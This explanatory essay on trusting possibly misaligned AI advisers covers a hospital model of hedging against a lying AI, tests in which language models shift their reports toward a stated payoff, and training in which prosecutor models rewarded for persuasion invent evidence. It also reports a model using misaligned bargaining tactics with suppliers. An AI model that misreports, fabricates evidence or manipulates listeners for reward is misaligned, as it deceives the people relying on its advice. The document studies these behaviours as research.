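If the hospital singles out q of every 100 patients, where q is at most 25, its payoff is between −q and +q. In Fudenberg and Liang's terms, *distrust* means giving the AI no additional attributes, so q is 0. *Trust* means giving it an attribute that could identify everyone who needs treatment, so q is 25.

Let α be the weight the hospital puts on the worst case, which can be read as the probability that the AI is misaligned. The hospital's average payoff is q(1 − 2α), so it should choose trust if α is below 1/2 and distrust if it is above. It would choose something in between if it had a separate limit on how much harm it could accept. For example, if 30 percent of patients needed treatment and the hospital was willing to risk treating 10 percent needlessly, it could single out 10 percent for treatment.

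This simple trade-off holds when fewer than a third or more than two thirds of patients need treatment. Between those shares, a misaligned AI has more opportunity to lie. With 40 percent in need, it could direct treatment to the larger group, leaving the hospital with a payoff of −60. To prevent this, the hospital can single out slightly fewer than 20 patients in every 100. The other group then has more than 80 patients, so even if it contained all 40 who needed treatment, they would make up less than half of it.

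This is the *hedge point*, where the payoff is about +20 with an aligned AI and −20 with a misaligned one. Moving from hedging to trust would add 20 to the payoff if the AI is aligned but subtract 40 if it is misaligned. The hospital should choose trust if α is below 1/3, hedging if it is between 1/3 and 1/2, and distrust if it is above 1/2.

A hospital with several subgroups of patients should reduce its trust in the AI in stages as α rises. In one of Fudenberg and Liang's examples, 65 percent of patients in one subgroup need treatment and 52 percent in another. By their formulas, the hospital should start hedging in the first subgroup when α reaches 12.5 percent, and in the second at about 48 percent. Hedging lets the AI affect the treatment of 30 percent of the first subgroup but only 4 percent of the second. The hospital should trust the AI longest where the hospital's own records are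 least informative, because hedging there would give up almost all of the AI's help.

### Why to single out rare groups with high need

So far, the hospital has known nothing about how much an attribute might reveal. Fudenberg and Liang also let it choose attributes whose predictive power it can limit. They find that if no more than a third of patients need treatment and α is in a middle range, the best attribute can prove that a patient needs treatment but never that a patient doesn't. For cardiac ablation, a treatment for irregular heartbeats, some patterns of episodes might be strong evidence that a patient needs it, but no pattern would rule out that need.

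Suppose 25 percent of patients need treatment and α is 1/2. The hospital then gains nothing on average from the AI if it can't limit the attribute's predictive power. If it can, the formulas imply that it should single out 13.4 patients in every 100. All of them may need treatment, but the hospital must know that at least 13.4 percent of each group do. With an aligned AI, the payoff can be as high as +13.4. A misaligned AI can get the hospital to treat 13.4 patients of whom only about 1.8 need it, for a payoff of −9.8. The average of the two payoffs is +1.8.

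The lower limit helps because a misaligned AI can no longer find a group in which nobody needs treatment. Raising the limit further would reduce the harm per patient but leave fewer patients for an aligned AI to identify. As α rises, the hospital should single out fewer patients. If 25 percent of patients need treatment, it should stop using the AI only when α reaches 2/3.

### What the hospital has to take for granted

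Few AI systems are likely to be perfectly aligned with their users or perfectly opposed to them. Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment to future work, but some partly misaligned systems would behave as badly as a hostile one. Suppose the company behind the AI earns a fee for each treatment. In the example with groups of 40 and 60, its AI would also direct treatment to the 60 who don't need it, because treating them brings in more fees than treating the 40 who do. But if the records allowed it to recommend treatment only for the 40, it would do so and they would benefit, whereas a hostile AI would tell the hospital not to treat them.

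An honest AI can also be wrong, but Fudenberg and Liang assume that both aligned and misaligned systems know exactly how the attributes relate to need. If an aligned system makes mistakes, a hospital that singles out only a few patients is protected against those too, as long as the report agrees with the hospital's records. However, the benefit of trusting the system is then smaller than the calculation suggests.

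The best and worst outcomes also assume that the attribute is as useful to the AI as it could be. Suppose 25 percent of patients need treatment and the hospital singles out 25 patients in every 100, but the attribute is unrelated to need. An aligned AI cannot use the attribute, but a misaligned one can still claim that all 25 need treatment when only about 6 do, which gives a payoff of −12.5. If many attributes are irrelevant, the hospital should therefore stop trusting the AI at a lower probability of misalignment than 1/2.

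Most of the protection comes from the hospital's records, which may be wrong or describe a different population. Suppose the hospital singles out 10 patients in every 100. If 25 percent of all patients need treatment and the records are accurate, a misaligned AI can cause at most 10 needless treatments. If the records wrongly put the figure at 45 percent, the AI can claim that half of the other 90 patients need treatment. The hospital will then treat all 90, up to 75 of whom may not need it.

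Bad records also make it harder for an aligned AI to help. If it reports the true figure of 25 percent, it contradicts the records, and the hospital concludes that it is lying. The hospital should therefore check its figures against a source that the AI can't influence, such as a fresh sample of patients, before deciding how much to let the AI see.

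## Language models tested as advisers with a reason to mislead

Fudenberg and Liang's hospital has to guess how likely its AI is to lie. Researchers can get some evidence on this by giving language models private information and a reason to misreport it. The preprint *Truthful AI Advisors* puts the models in the place of the department head in example A.

In each prompt, the researchers gave the model the true state (a number between 0 and 1), its bias and both sides' payoff formulas, and asked it for one short message to the receiver. They used 200 states, five biases from 0 to 0.12 and three main versions of the prompt. One was neutral, one instructed the model to maximise its own payoff, and one included a statement that accurate and honest communication was important. They began with four models and later added four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Including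 some further prompts, they logged 39,569 calls. They left Llama-3.3-70B out of the pooled results because it broke the format rules 16 percent of the time.

The researchers measured information by dividing the scale into 20 equal bins and calculating what fraction of the uncertainty about the state's bin the messages removed. A score of 1 means the receiver can always identify the bin, and 0 means she learns nothing. The last two columns give the receiver's expected loss, first in the most informative equilibrium and then if she believes a number that is too high by exactly the bias.

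| Bias | Information, equilibrium | Information, models | Receiver's loss, equilibrium | Receiver's loss, believing the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.0132 | 0.0016 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.0263 | 0.0064 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.0352 | 0.0144 |

The models became less informative as the bias grew, as theory predicts, but they always revealed far more than the equilibrium allows. Human senders overcommunicate too. The models mostly overcommunicated by stating the true number plus their bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 percent of their reports were within 0.002 of that sum. With no bias, they reported the true number exactly.

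### Who is misled by a shifted number

A model that reports the true state plus its bias, like the used-car seller who always adds 10, misleads only a receiver who believes the number. A receiver who knows the model does this can subtract the bias and learn the exact state.

The trusting receiver still does better than she would in equilibrium (see the last two columns of the table). When she accepts the number, she in effect delegates the decision, which is better for her than cheap talk when the bias is this small.

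A receiver who subtracts the adviser's bias has to know how large it is. If a company raised its assistant's bias from 0.04 to 0.12 without telling her, she would keep subtracting 0.04, and her actions would be 0.08 too high.

Adding the bias once is the best reply to a receiver who believes every number, and level-1 senders do this in the experiments on limited foresight. The prompt didn't say how the receiver would interpret the messages, so the models' behaviour could reflect either limited foresight or a guess that she would believe them.

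### Why vagueness would not have paid

The results of *Truthful AI Advisors* do not show that the models gave up a higher payoff to be informative, because the receiver was a statistical formula that the researchers fitted to each model's own messages and the true states behind them. The formula accounted for whatever rule a model followed and estimated the state as accurately as the messages allowed.

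This puts the model in nearly the same position as a committed sender, and a committed department head does best by revealing everything. At a bias of 0.01, the sender's average loss is 0.0001 under full revelation and 0.0034 in the equilibrium with seven intervals. In true cheap talk the sender can't achieve the lower loss, but here the formula adjusted to any exaggeration, so a model that played the equilibrium would only have increased its own loss.

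The researchers also tested whether each model could find the most informative equilibrium when told how many intervals it has. They counted how often the model's message named the equilibrium interval that contained the true state. In a second test, they gave a number that was too high by two, for which no equilibrium exists. The table shows the range of results across the four positive biases.

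| Model | Named a correct interval, right number given | Named a correct interval, wrong number given |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84–99% | 9–35% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65–80% | 0–2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27–64% | 0–1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 20–45% | 0–1% |
| The four models without reasoning | under 1% | under 1% |

All four reasoning models sometimes produced the correct intervals, but only with the hint. They may have worked out the intervals or remembered them, since the standard formula for this example is probably in their training data. Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes ignored the impossible number and gave the true intervals, which suggests that it wasn't just fitting intervals to whatever number it received. GPT-5.5 mostly answered with labels such as "Interval 9", so its results are consistent with either explanation.

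Using the hint raised the sender's loss in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias. When the researchers asked the reasoning models directly what each side wanted, the models answered correctly in 41 of 45 cases, so misunderstanding the payoffs doesn't explain why they failed to play the equilibrium unprompted.

### How a decoding error reversed the result

The first analysis of these hinted messages suggested the opposite. The original program took the first number in each message and fitted a straight line between those numbers and the true states. That works when every message is a bare number like 0.52. But a hinted model might write "Interval 7" in one message and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" in another, and the program treated 7 and 0.51 as values on the same scale.

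At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the seven theoretical intervals exactly in 80 percent of its messages, but the program counted only two distinguishable messages and calculated an information score of 0.17. After the researchers wrote a separate rule for each type of message, the count rose to six and the score to 0.54, close to the equilibrium score of 0.53. A second error had prevented the program from counting more than two intervals.

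The researchers found the problem by reading the messages, and the table above is based on checking the text directly, without a fitted formula. Their main result for unhinted messages also depends on how the receiver reads them. When they replaced the number-reading program with one that compared the general meaning of sentences, it couldn't tell one number from another, so messages that revealed nearly everything looked like babbling.

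### What a payoff in a prompt can represent

A model gains nothing when the receiver chooses a higher number. Its payoff is a formula in the prompt, and it may add the bias because it treats the formula as a description of its task. The models acted on the payoff even under the neutral prompt, which never told them to maximise it. A prompt that stressed honesty instead made almost no difference to how much the messages revealed, and the pooled figure of 99.5 percent includes results from that prompt.

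This is a reasonable model of a company that writes its interests into an assistant's hidden instructions. For example, a shop could mention that it earns more on one brand without asking the assistant to mislead anyone. The benchmark suggests that some models would slant their reports in the shop's favour, though models may be less honest in an abstract game than in a conversation with a customer who could lose money.

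The same models might do more harm if they could send only a few different messages. When a model shifts a number, a user who knows the size of the shift can still work out the true value. In "The Confidence Game", the agent could report only high or low confidence, so the user had no way to correct for a bluff.

Describing a model's interests in a prompt is a poor way to test the effect of interests that are never written down. If a developer trains an assistant by rewarding it for sales, it may answer differently even when the prompt never mentions payoffs. To measure that effect, researchers have to let the model learn from rewards.

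### Algorithms that learn to talk

The simplest learning senders start without a language, sending arbitrary messages and learning by trial and error which ones earn higher rewards. Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, simulated a sender and a receiver that both learned this way while playing Crawford and Sobel's game. The pair came close to the equilibrium that gives both sides their highest expected payoff before the state is known, and communicated about as much as theory allows.

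*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) keeps the learning sender but pairs it with a receiver who always knows the sender's current rule and responds optimally. The sender keeps an estimate of the payoff it has received from each message in each state. It usually sends the message with the highest estimate and occasionally tries one at random.

Suppose the two sides have the same interests and start out babbling. By chance, the sender begins to use one message slightly more often when the state is 0.3. The receiver responds to that message with an action slightly closer to 0.3. This makes the message more useful to the sender in that state, so the sender uses it even more often there. In states far from 0.3, the message becomes less useful and the sender stops using it. Babbling therefore breaks down on its own, and in 1,000 simulations that began with babbling,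 on a grid of 21 states, the sender always ended up providing at least 98 percent of the benefit of full information.

It never reached 100 percent, even when the researchers started with full revelation, partly because the sender experiments at random. The message "0.1" may be an experiment sent in some other state, so a receiver who hears it chooses an action slightly closer to the middle. The sender then has a reason to exaggerate in the other direction, and it can end up using one message for several states near the end of the scale.

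With a biased sender, Calvano and colleagues find that no equilibrium of the game is stable under this kind of learning. In their simulations, the sender typically uses a single message for all states above some threshold. Below the threshold it reveals almost everything, but it keeps changing which message it uses for each state. In each state it has an incentive to use the message for the next state up, the receiver adjusts, and the sender moves up again. The seller who adds 10 and then 20 does the same, but here the receiver always catches up. Both sides do better than in the most informative equilibrium.

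The two studies disagree about whether a biased sender's behaviour stabilises, and the difference between their receivers may explain why. The second study's favourable result applies to receivers who know the sender's rule or learn it faster than the sender changes it, so it would not apply to a customer who consults an assistant twice a year.

In both studies, the sender's preferred action rises with the state, as the department head's does. By contrast, a sender rewarded only for convictions, like the prosecutor in example B, gets the same reward for a conviction whether or not he told the truth.

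### Testing how well models persuade

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used rewards of this second kind. They took controversial claims from four collections of debates and had one language model try to persuade another to support them. The receiver gave its position on a scale from 1 ("strongly oppose") to 7 ("strongly support"). The persuader's score was the number of points the receiver moved, whether or not the claim was true.

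With Llama-3.1-8B as the receiver, DeepSeek-R1 gained 0.23 points on average with one message and 1.27 over three rounds. GPT-4o gained 0.06 and 0.62. These models date from early 2025 or earlier. Cheng and You also trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, by rewarding it for persuasion, and its score over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38. The training also helped the model persuade receivers it had not been trained with.

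The scores depended heavily on who was listening:

| Receiver | Llama-3.2-3B, untrained, one message | DeepSeek-R1, one message | DeepSeek-R1, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.61 | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.21 | 1.48 | 1.81 |

When each persuader sent one message, the weakest one facing Mistral-7B scored about five times as high as the strongest one facing Llama-3.1-8B, so a score from a single receiver is a poor measure of how persuasive a model is in general. Forty-five people read transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 persuading Llama-3.1-8B and judged Llama's changes of position mostly reasonable, but this doesn't show that people would have changed their own minds as much.

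The test is also a loose version of Bayesian persuasion. The persuader writes its message after learning the state, without having committed to a rule, so the concave closure does not describe what it can achieve. To study disclosure, Cheng and You measured how similar a model's messages were from one round to the next. Larger models varied their messages more, which Cheng and You take as a sign that these models adapt what they disclose. But a persuader can change its wording without revealing anything new, or reveal a decisive fact in nearly the same words as before. The results are therefore only weak evidence that stronger models were better at choosing what to reveal, though they are good evidence that those models were more persuasive.

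### Training a prosecutor

A model rewarded for persuasion is rewarded for false claims as well as true ones if the listener believes them. Wei and colleagues examined what models learn from such a reward in the experiment that raised fabrications more than fourfold. They used records of 1,221 criminal trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A small model, Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, played the prosecutor and had a numbered list of the evidence in the case. They prompted it to choose what to reveal and to be honest about it. A larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played the juror and gave a probability of guilt after each of three rounds.

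The researchers trained the prosecutors on 1,121 of the trials and tested them on the other 100. The reward was the rise in the probability the juror assigned to guilt, plus a small bonus for using the right format. Some jurors started at 50 percent. Others, described as stubborn, started at 10 percent and had instructions to demand overwhelming proof.

Before training, Qwen3-4B raised a stubborn juror's probability by 0.49 on average, and Qwen3-8B by 0.37. After 100 training steps, both raised it by 0.86. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. In one trial, a trained prosecutor cited a surveillance video from a pub.

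A rational juror's average posterior has to equal her prior. If 10 percent was the right prior and she understood how the prosecutors behaved, she would still be at 10 percent on average after hearing them. These jurors ended up at about 96 percent, so either the prior was much too low for these trials or the jurors were much too trusting. Their prompt made them trusting by telling them that the prosecutor might withhold evidence but that whatever he revealed was always true.

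The juror therefore reasoned as if she were in a disclosure game, while the prosecutor could say anything. She was sceptical about what he left out but had no reason to doubt the evidence he presented. The experiment shows that rewarding persuasion can teach an adviser to invent evidence when the listener can't check claims and nobody punishes false ones. Inventing evidence would have brought the prosecutor much less reward if the juror could have looked up each item.

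Training reinforced whatever persuaded the juror, whether honest or dishonest. Wei and colleagues classified 42 tactics in 8,800 trials and compared each one with how far the juror's view moved. Plain logical argument was among the tactics most strongly associated with success, as were inventing evidence, distorting it and telling the juror what to believe.

The researchers also tested the same prosecutors, without further training, as sellers trying to get a buyer to view a house. The seller knew up to five facts about the house, such as whether it had a garage or was quiet. The trained models invented substantially more claims than the untrained ones, and Qwen3-8B invented more than twice as many as it did before training. Training unrelated to selling could therefore lead an assistant to mislead customers. These were small models, though a 14-billion-parameter version showed a similar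 pattern. Wei and colleagues also cite a test by Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 5, a more capable model, used misaligned tactics to bargain with suppliers.

### Did the models know they were lying?

Sobel counts a statement as a lie only if the speaker believes it is false. Wei and colleagues therefore collected invented claims from different stages of training and asked the models whether each one was true according to the evidence. They asked once outside the trial and once by interrupting the prosecutor just before the claim.

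Late in training, models invented claims that were easier to recognise as false than the ones they had invented earlier. But late-training models were worse at recognising any given set of false claims, and all the models made more mistakes when the question interrupted the trial. Some of the invented claims were therefore probably errors rather than lies.

The researchers then trained the prosecutors to recognise invented evidence while still rewarding them for persuasion. The prosecutors became almost perfect at recognising it but used about as many misaligned tactics as before. One would expect this if making false claims still earned them the reward.

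### Putting a price on false claims

Instructions and good examples reduced forbidden tactics only at first. Wei and colleagues gave the prosecutors a list of permitted and forbidden tactics. Before training, this reduced the use of forbidden tactics by 6 percent in Qwen3-4B and 14 percent in Qwen3-8B. Practising on clean arguments written by GPT-5.4-mini reduced it further. Once training rewarded persuasion alone, the forbidden tactics soon returned, even when the model's written reasoning showed knowledge of the rules.

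A penalty worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of forbidden tactic that another model detected in a trial. This cut the number of misaligned tactics by more than half over 200 steps in the models with the list of tactics. Adding the clean examples raised the reduction to 72 percent for Qwen3-4B and 61 percent for Qwen3-8B.

The penalty works like Kartik's lying cost, and it also limited the gains in persuasion. With the list and the penalty, persuasion improved by 27 and 26 percent, compared with roughly 75 and 130 percent when the reward was for persuasion alone. Starting from the clean examples raised the smaller gains to 31 and 49 percent. The prosecutors found some honest ways to be more convincing, but fewer than dishonest ones.

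The penalty depended on whether the prosecutor had used a tactic, not how often, so a prosecutor who had already invented one witness could invent five more without increasing it. In Kartik's model, however, the penalty rises with the size of the lie. The prosecutor's penalty reduced coercive tactics, such as telling the juror what to conclude, more than it reduced false and distorted claims.

Such a penalty also depends on the auditor. Here, the model that checked for forbidden tactics also played the juror. Human reviewers agreed with 95 percent of its decisions about tactics, but they reviewed only 30 trials and could see those decisions.

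### How people respond to an AI adviser

The receivers so far have been formulas or other models. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested human receivers, though with advisers who had nothing to gain. Participants in a lottery for £97 decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, and others decided without a discussion. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

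| | AI adviser | Human adviser | No adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |
| Adviser affirmed what the person planned to do | 87% | 47% | n/a |
| Adviser suggested an amount | 64% | 33% | n/a |
| Average amount suggested | £36.70 | £35.90 | n/a |
| Words from the adviser | 525 | 65 | n/a |

Participants rated the AI adviser as much more trustworthy, rational and convincing than the human one. But the differences in donations were small enough to be due to chance. The experiment can't rule out a moderate effect, such as the AI lowering donations by up to £10 compared with no advice.

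One likely reason for the similar donations is that the two kinds of adviser suggested almost the same amounts. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, but in conversation it seems to have adapted its advice to what each person already wanted. Testing a model on its own, as *Truthful AI Advisors* does, may therefore give a misleading picture of the advice it gives to people.

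High trustworthiness ratings also don't show that people will follow an adviser or notice if it has an interest of its own. In this experiment, the more an adviser, human or AI, seemed to agree with participants, the less manipulative they thought it was. This is only a correlation, but if agreement does make people less suspicious, a sales assistant could praise a customer's taste before recommending the more expensive product. To test whether people discount advice from an AI with a stake in the decision, researchers would have to give the AI such a stake and tell only some participants about it.
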